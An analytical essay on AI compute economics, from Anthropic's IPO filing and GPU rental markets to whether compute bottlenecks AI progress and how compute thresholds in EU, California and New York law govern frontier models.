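In an updated filing on 2 November, part of its application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic listed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

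Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the year to September 2027, with most of the total due later. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so without further growth those payments would exceed its revenue even before salaries and other costs. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could survive a bad year. But the later commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast.

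Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but the company would still owe most of the money it has committed to compute. Its revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter growth by about $600 million.

Committing to too little compute is also expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter on the filing, reports that Anthropic received $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter. The filing says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because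 of the short-term compute and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

A simple calculation shows why a lab may still choose to commit to more than it expects to need. Suppose a chip costs L per hour on a long contract and S on a short one, and p is the chance that the lab will need it. The long contract costs L in any case, while waiting costs p × S on average, so committing is cheaper when

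p > L/S.

If short-term compute costs twice as much, the lab should reserve any chip it has at least a one-in-two chance of needing. If it costs three times as much, a one-in-three chance is enough. The threshold is lower still if the lab can resell unused capacity, or if a shortage would drive customers away. At these prices, labs that plan sensibly will sometimes end up with chips they don't need.

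Anthropic tries to keep some flexibility in Anthropic Direct, its programme of dedicated data centres, by securing buildings and power early and waiting to commit to chips until it is surer how many it needs. It mostly leases these data centres. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year with $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its power agreements last 20 years.

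About $213.8 billion of the commitments are less firm, because Anthropic can end some of them and others depend on whether a supplier gets financing, buildings or permits. Nearly all of these payments fall after September 2027. Anthropic could therefore cancel part of its expansion, but it could also fail to get capacity it was counting on.

Large fixed costs also make it harder to delay a model, because the lab has to pay them whether or not the model is on sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

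### Signs of a surplus

In late November and early December, several reports suggested that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Soon afterwards, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups had committed to too many servers and were quietly trying to rent out the excess. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that one of them is a well-known company with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month, which pays for its rented servers even when it has no training run to put on them.

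钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* summarises the two main findings of a SemiAnalysis report to clients. SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, and Anthropic, a much larger tenant, had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering those H200s from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

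These rents are still very high. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' surveys found prices of about $1.60 an hour for an H200 and $3.30 for a GB200 chip, apparently on three-year contracts. Even after SpaceX's cuts, both chips cost about three times as much, though part of the difference is the premium for a shorter contract. In a real glut, prices would have fallen much further.

The cut also lowered the rate for small clusters to roughly what Anthropic and Google were already paying for large ones. SpaceX had been charging small customers a higher rate, but by late November it apparently could no longer do so.

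Anthropic's decision to give up the H200s is harder to interpret. They are about 4% of the compute it had at the end of 2025, and they are older chips, far less productive than GB200 racks for serving large models. Anthropic had said it planned to replace expensive short-term compute as its long-term capacity arrived, so giving up its least useful rented chips first fits that plan. Slower revenue growth may also have contributed. Anthropic would probably have kept the H200s if it were still as short of compute as it was in the spring.

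The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that companies that rent chips to run other people's models were still struggling to get enough capacity, and that some had begun to buy their own. A shortage and a surplus can exist at the same time, because a company that needs chips around the clock can't rely on servers that a start-up has free only between training runs.

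The evidence so far suggests a looser market for small clusters and older chips, but it doesn't show that the leading labs have more of the newest chips than they can use. Musk said in November that SpaceX would gladly take back Anthropic's capacity, but that the opposite was more likely. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports his suggestion that Anthropic could ask for another 10 gigawatts. Because SpaceX rents this capacity to Anthropic, Musk has a strong incentive to talk up demand. Anthropic's decisions about whether to keep its two SpaceX agreements will be better evidence. It can first give notice on one in January 2027 and on the other in March, before much of its replacement capacity is due.

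## Whether compute is what limits AI progress

Strong demand for compute doesn't prove that compute limits AI progress, because a lab can have too few chips to serve its customers while a lack of better ideas holds up its research. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, April 2026) reported that several frontier labs feared they had bought too little compute. That supports only the weaker claim that labs want more compute than they can get.

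The stronger claim is that increasing compute by a given percentage would speed up progress more than increasing any other input, such as researchers or data, by the same percentage, with all else fixed. The comparison uses percentages because chips and people have no common unit. If 10% more compute would speed up progress by 5%, and 10% more researchers would speed it up by 3%, then compute limits progress more than the number of researchers does. Economists call the percentage speedup divided by the percentage increase in an input an elasticity, which here is 0.5 for compute and 0.3 for researchers.

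Spending is a rough guide to these elasticities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lab that buys the cheapest mix of research inputs spends on each in proportion to its elasticity. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training its models. Its cloud bill was $6.8 billion, which leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, including all staff. Even if all of that $2.9 billion went to research, the $4.1 billion for training compute would still have been about 59% of research spending.

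This favours the stronger claim, at least for Anthropic. A lab that can't get all the chips it wants spends less on them than the rule implies, so the true elasticity may be even higher. But the rule applies only to small changes, and it assumes the lab knows what helps its research.

### How to measure better algorithms

Better algorithms and data let a lab reach the same result with less compute. If a new method needs a quarter as many FLOP as the old one, it has a compute-equivalent gain of four.

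Researchers can estimate this gain by choosing a level of performance and tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. The results can be very noisy. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain per month, or 244 million-fold per year.

The other approach is to fit one formula to many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* for models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The formula also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly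 false.

Newer estimates disagree even more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold, while Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6-fold.

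Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Gundlach holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out any gain from better data. MIRI looks at how much less compute newer models need to match older ones, and includes the later stages of training. A developer can make a small model with little compute by training it on a larger model's answers, but these estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including answers from larger models, explains a large part of the measured gain.

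### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

The researchers started with a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had each saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total gain to about 76 times, which is still 290 times too small.

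Most of the missing gain may depend on scale. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old design and C^(−b) with the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to

C^(1 − a/b),

so if b is larger than a, the new design's advantage keeps growing as labs add compute. The experiments fit this pattern. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high level of error, but 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

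Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching to an early Transformer gives a gain of 352 times, and better balancing model size and training text multiplies the gain by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360 times. The Transformer and the better balance, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. A developer who had kept training very small models would have gained less than a factor of 100.

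The study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the estimated difference between the two exponents changes by 25%, but the trends could change at larger scales in ways that small models don't reveal. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else invented after 2023.

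If the finding holds, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains that researchers usually credit to algorithms. But labs may have found methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up and so looked for such methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that with a fixed amount of compute, researchers might instead find ways to make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do. We can't tell from history how well that would work, because the leading labs' compute has never stopped growing.

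### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example cited to argue that clever engineering can replace compute. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The main phase used 2.664 million of those hours and ran on 2,048 H800s for less than two months. Adapting the model to longer passages took 119,000 hours, and the remaining training took 5,000.

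DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. If the final run took 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending, the range Denain and Wu found at three other companies, the total compute behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million.

DeepSeek's reported cost for the final run itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses ordinary scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, within about 10% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported.

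*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from a design that needs less arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful work per hour as Meta's, which is impressive given their slower links and the extra communication between chips that a mixture-of-experts model requires.

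So a lab with good engineers could match a recent rival with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek could still have used more compute. Its chief executive said chip export restrictions, not money, were the company's problem. DeepSeek also used about three times as much compute to train the larger V4 model.

Efficient methods don't remove the advantage of having more chips either, because richer labs can copy them. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A lab that borrows ideas has to work out which ones matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run, while the leading labs keep improving their models. Borrowing should at least let a lab skip some experiments and therefore put a larger share of its spending into final training runs. MiniMax's relatively large share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's.

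### Can researchers replace compute?

With more researchers but no more chips, a lab could design its experiments more carefully and run fewer or smaller ones. Economists often describe this trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is above one, labour can replace compute well enough that adding labour alone can increase research effort without limit. When σ is below one, effort approaches a ceiling set by the amount of compute. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows if a lab adds researchers but no compute, starting from equal amounts and weights of labour and compute.

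| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which replies to the bottleneck argument, quotes Epoch AI's view that even this value would make an acceleration driven only by software fizzle out. Epoch AI also acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. The manufacturing estimate is a weak guide to AI research because no manufacturer has ever increased its workforce a thousandfold while keeping the same machines.

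Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI labs buy. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs follows

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant.

If compute can easily replace researchers, a lab will buy much more compute per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used headcount estimates, wages from financial statements and job postings, and rental prices for the chips each lab probably used.

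Measuring research compute in FLOP gave σ = 2.58, so compute and researchers appear to be good substitutes. But ideas that work in a small model can fail in a large one, so Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. This gave σ = −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

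The results differ because FLOPs became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that experiments at frontier scale became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on FLOPs, as they would if compute could replace people. But they also kept paying for frontier-scale experiments as the price rose, which is consistent with people being unable to replace those experiments.

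The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A different constant ratio would do no harm, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results. The assumption also keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the −0.10 badly wrong. The 2.58 depends on how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

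### AI researchers need chips too

σ matters most if AI can do the research itself, because a lab could then add researchers far faster than it could hire people. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems would improve their own algorithms so that the same chips could run more or better AI researchers, and progress would keep accelerating without new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this can't happen if σ is below one, unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they think is unlikely.

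For now, AI research seems to be increasing the demand for compute. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The returns to spending more on AI agents can also fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding gains at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' result comes from a single run, so other runs could look better.

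Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They assume that algorithms improve in step with research effort, so a 6.5-point gain would also have to multiply research effort by 2.7, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point since early 2025, and even that is probably too high. Progress therefore still seems to depend on adding compute and people, though each new point appears to help research more than the last.

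Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining acceleration plausible even if σ is below one. The paper's model divides research into tasks and assumes a σ of 0.61 between them, a value borrowed from an earlier model. For progress to accelerate, AI has to take over new tasks quickly and become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. Recent trends comfortably meet the first condition but barely meet the second. Progress accelerates in 49% of simulations, which Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent the acceleration.

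Factors other than compute could also hold back AI progress. Forethought (2026), in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, expects a lack of data to slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling both researchers and compute need not double progress, because two teams may make the same discovery.

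Cunningham and colleagues propose an easy way to test the bottleneck claim directly, which is for labs to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Randomly varying how many researchers and how much compute each team gets would provide better evidence, but a lab would have to set aside scarce chips for the experiment.

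## Why governments regulate AI through compute

Compute is probably the easiest limit on AI progress for a government to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. Its 19 authors come from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and they differ on which policies would be desirable. They rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model itself, on whether a regulator can detect them, count them and deny people access to them (excludability), and whether they come from only a few suppliers.

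| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

In most industries, safety rules apply to finished products. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules for AI too, but think these rules can't prevent the worst harms on their own, because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to find. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on one solid-state drive or in the memory of three Blackwell chips. A thief could run a stolen copy on equipment that no regulator would notice, whereas training the model takes thousands of chips.

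A model can also do damage out of proportion to how widely it is used, since a single user could design a pathogen with it. A lab may run a dangerous model internally before it sells anything. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments have to monitor development as well as use, and that compute is the most practical input to monitor.

### Testing the argument on GB200 clusters

The largest clusters are easy to detect. A site with 400,000 GB200 chips draws more than a gigawatt, and Epoch AI tracks the construction of such sites with satellite images. But far smaller clusters can reach the compute thresholds in current laws. A hundred racks, or 7,200 chips, need about 20 megawatts including cooling, which is ordinary for a data centre.

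Satellite images also can't show what a building's computers are doing or who is using them. Meta's site in New Albany handled ordinary web traffic before it became an AI cluster, and Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns. Sastry and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large jobs to the government.

A government can cut off a company's access to compute most effectively before the chips are delivered or when the company rents them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a government could cut off most of it through a handful of providers. A company that owns its racks can keep running them unless the chips have a built-in remote control.

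Outsiders will find compute harder to count than the "high" rating suggests. Suppose a regulator learns that a customer rented 100 GB200 racks for 90 days. The customer could have used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, if it trained in 16-bit arithmetic at the 18% utilisation that Marin's plan implies, or 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, if it trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. The developer can estimate the total much more accurately, because it knows the model's size and the number of training tokens.

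A rule about peak speed is ambiguous unless it specifies a number format. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations a second, but it didn't specify a format. Without zero-skipping, that threshold equals 40,000 GB200 chips at 16 bits, 20,000 at 8 bits or 10,000 at 4 bits.

The concentrated supply chain is the strongest part of the argument for regulating AI through compute. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90% and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90%. They also noted that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Google's and Amazon's chips have since made the design stage less concentrated. But TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory still dominate manufacturing, and new factories take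 years to build, so a government with influence over these companies won't lose it quickly.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues think compute could help governments in three ways: they could see who is developing what, steer resources, and enforce rules.

To track AI compute, governments can start with public information, as Epoch AI does, and add mandatory reports from developers and cloud companies. An international registry of every AI chip sale would be more ambitious. Labs can also volunteer information. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they allocate their compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures. Such figures would help show how much of a lab's compute goes into building the next model, which can't be determined from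 chip counts.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls restrict some countries' access to it, while public compute programmes provide it to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The US National AI Research Resource offers researchers time on computers that agencies and companies provide, and EuroHPC buys supercomputers for shared use in Europe. California's SB 53, known mainly for its AI safety rules, also set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, though the state still has to fund it.

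These programmes are small by the labs' standards. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, has about 24,000 Hopper chips, equal to 1.4% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400, or 0.3%. These machines are useful for academic research but could not train a rival to the leading models.

Europe plans to go further, with seven AI "gigafactories" costing about €30 billion in total, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026). Colossus 2 alone had cost roughly that much by June.

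Sastry and colleagues also mention that many economists would rather give people money than goods, and that free chips are of little use without staff who know how to use them. They think the best case for public compute is defence. Better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous models on hardware that nobody can control, so governments could use large clusters now to develop protection against cyberattacks and pathogens.

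Enforcement could mean denying chips to a developer that breaks the rules, or building limits into the hardware. One proposal would restrict the links between chips, so that buyers could run small jobs but not combine thousands of chips for a training run. This might work because much of the GB200's advantage on large models comes from its links. The restriction would also make the chips worse at serving large mixture-of-experts models.

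### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. The European Union, California and New York all have one.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year for the full set of duties | Over $500 million a year |
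| Who counts | The developer, which notifies the European Commission | The developer | The developer, which registers with the state |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, secure it against theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
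| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, power to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

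The EU counts all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time, or by using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Failed experiments and models that the developer never releases don't count.

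California's law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. Developers with higher revenue must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

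New York amended its law to follow California's more closely. The state has opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

There is no federal equivalent. The 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that includes independent audits, but *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

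All three laws rely mainly on developers to count their own compute. This works reasonably well for OpenAI or Google, which exceed the thresholds by so much that a factor-of-two error wouldn't matter, but less well for developers near a threshold.

By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, the main training phase of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3% below the EU threshold, so the later phases almost certainly put the model over it. Beam's main phase took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GB300 chips. Those chips could have done 6.4 × 10^25 operations in that time at their 16-bit peak, so Beam crossed the threshold if they averaged more than about 11% of peak. Generating text during reinforcement learning leaves the arithmetic circuits mostly idle, so the true average could be above or below that.

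### How quickly a cluster reaches the thresholds

A GB200 rack has a dense 16-bit peak of 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it would take

10^26 / (0.4 × 1.8 × 10^17) ≈ 1.4 × 10^9 seconds,

or 44 years, to reach California's threshold.

| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One GB200 rack (72 chips) | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 293 days |
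| 100 GB200 racks (7,200 chips) | 16 days | 161 days |
| 100,000 GB200 chips | 28 hours | 12 days |

Each of these times would be a third shorter with 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. The operator of a large cluster could cross the EU threshold in a weekend, but a university with one rack need not worry about any of these laws.

Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million GB200 chip-hours. This would cost about $92 million at the $3.30 per hour that SemiAnalysis found in August 2025, or $320 million at the roughly $11.50 that Google seems to be paying SpaceX. The threshold therefore leaves out anyone who can't spend around $100 million on a single model. The EU threshold costs a tenth as much to reach and has no revenue condition, so it affects many more companies, including start-ups.

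### Training compute as a measure of risk

The laws use the compute a developer puts into a model as a proxy for what the model can do. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that the relationship between the two is too uncertain for a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

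Models that perform about equally well can differ widely in training compute. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, although the two performed about equally well. The EU presumption, which applies above 10^25 FLOP, therefore covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, unless DeepSeek's other training work tripled its total. Compute is a worse guide to the capabilities of small specialised models. Sastry and colleagues consider it a good rough indicator for general-purpose frontier models but not for narrow ones, such as a model built for military use.

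*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, concedes most of this and defends thresholds as an "initial filter". A threshold would only identify which models need closer scrutiny, and the developer's obligations would depend on the testing that follows. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, likewise concludes that lawmakers use compute because it identifies potentially dangerous models easily, if imperfectly.

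A compute threshold is a good filter as long as there is a way to correct its mistakes. Under the EU law, developers can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. California's law has no such procedure for individual models. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

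### Efficiency gains and a fixed line

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four years. One GB200 rack could complete that training in about 200 days, compared with 44 years for today's 10^26 FLOP. Developers using far less compute than the threshold will eventually be able to build models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

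Pilz, Heim and Brown made this argument in 2023, but they also described an opposing effect. When a method becomes more efficient, the labs with the most compute can use it too, so they will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability. Rules for the largest developers would then give a government some warning before the capability spreads. Gundlach and colleagues' work on the origins of algorithmic progress supports this, since it suggests that many of the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale. But the warning may be short, because DeepSeek-V3 came out only five months after Llama 3.1 405B.

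Lawmakers would have to lower a compute threshold as methods improve to keep covering the same capabilities, but raise it to keep covering only the leading labs. If the compute used in frontier training runs has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs now use about 50 times California's threshold and 500 times the EU's. California's revenue condition eases the conflict because the state can leave its threshold unchanged without placing the full duties on small companies.

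Heim and Koessler discuss an alternative called "effective compute", which multiplies the actual compute by the gain from better methods. But researchers disagree too much about that gain. Estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, so after two years the adjusted figure for the same training run could vary by a factor of 1,400.

### Compute the thresholds leave out

A reasoning model can solve harder problems by generating more text before it answers. This takes compute at serving time, which the thresholds don't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found that none imposes a duty for serving a model.

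Counting training compute but not serving compute leads to odd results. The arithmetic used to generate an answer counts towards the total during reinforcement learning, but not when the model generates the same answer for a customer. Adding serving compute to the total wouldn't make much sense either. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model could produce about 1,000 trillion tokens before it had used 10^26 FLOP, and it would be no more dangerous at the end than at the start. The relevant measure is the compute used on a single task, which can't be worked out from the number of chips.

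Large-scale serving still needs large clusters, so Sastry and colleagues think governments could at least identify who has the most serving capacity. That would help against a company running millions of AI agents, but not against a small group with a stolen model and a few chips. A related problem, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), is that threshold rules place duties on developers but put few limits on who can use the finished model.

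According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a developer can also build a frontier-level model below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, or enlarging a smaller one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute, so ordinary fine-tuning is far below that level.

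Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, is also hard to capture with a compute threshold. The EU counts the compute used to generate the answers, but generating 1 trillion tokens with the larger DeepSeek-V4 model takes only about 10^23 FLOP, 1% of the EU threshold. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, even though much of the small model's ability comes from that training. An early version of the RAISE Act tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million.

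Splitting a training run between sites doesn't avoid the thresholds, which apply to total compute wherever the chips are, but it does make the run harder to detect. So far, the largest runs over the public internet have used 6 × 10^23 FLOP or less, well below both thresholds.

### Who gains power from controlling compute

Control over compute can also be abused. Sastry and colleagues warn that it could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets, and concentrate power in whoever decides who gets chips. A regulator that collected details of every large training run would be an obvious target for spies, and its employees could take what they learned to a competitor or another country.

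To limit these dangers, they would exempt small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI. They would impose controls in advance only for risks serious enough to justify them, review the list of controlled technology periodically, and add legal safeguards against misuse.

The objection is much stronger against some policies than others. A threshold like California's doesn't let the state decide who can buy chips, and its paperwork is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. A government that licenses training runs or can switch off chips remotely has far more power over its citizens and other countries. Leaving compute to the market also allows concentration. Five companies already own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a well-designed public programme could spread access more widely.

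### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

OpenAI proposed a different measure for limits on AI in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November 2026. The essay called for common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Labs would promise not to exceed a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of a test text, its average error, or loss, over N tokens is

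loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of four. Lower is better.

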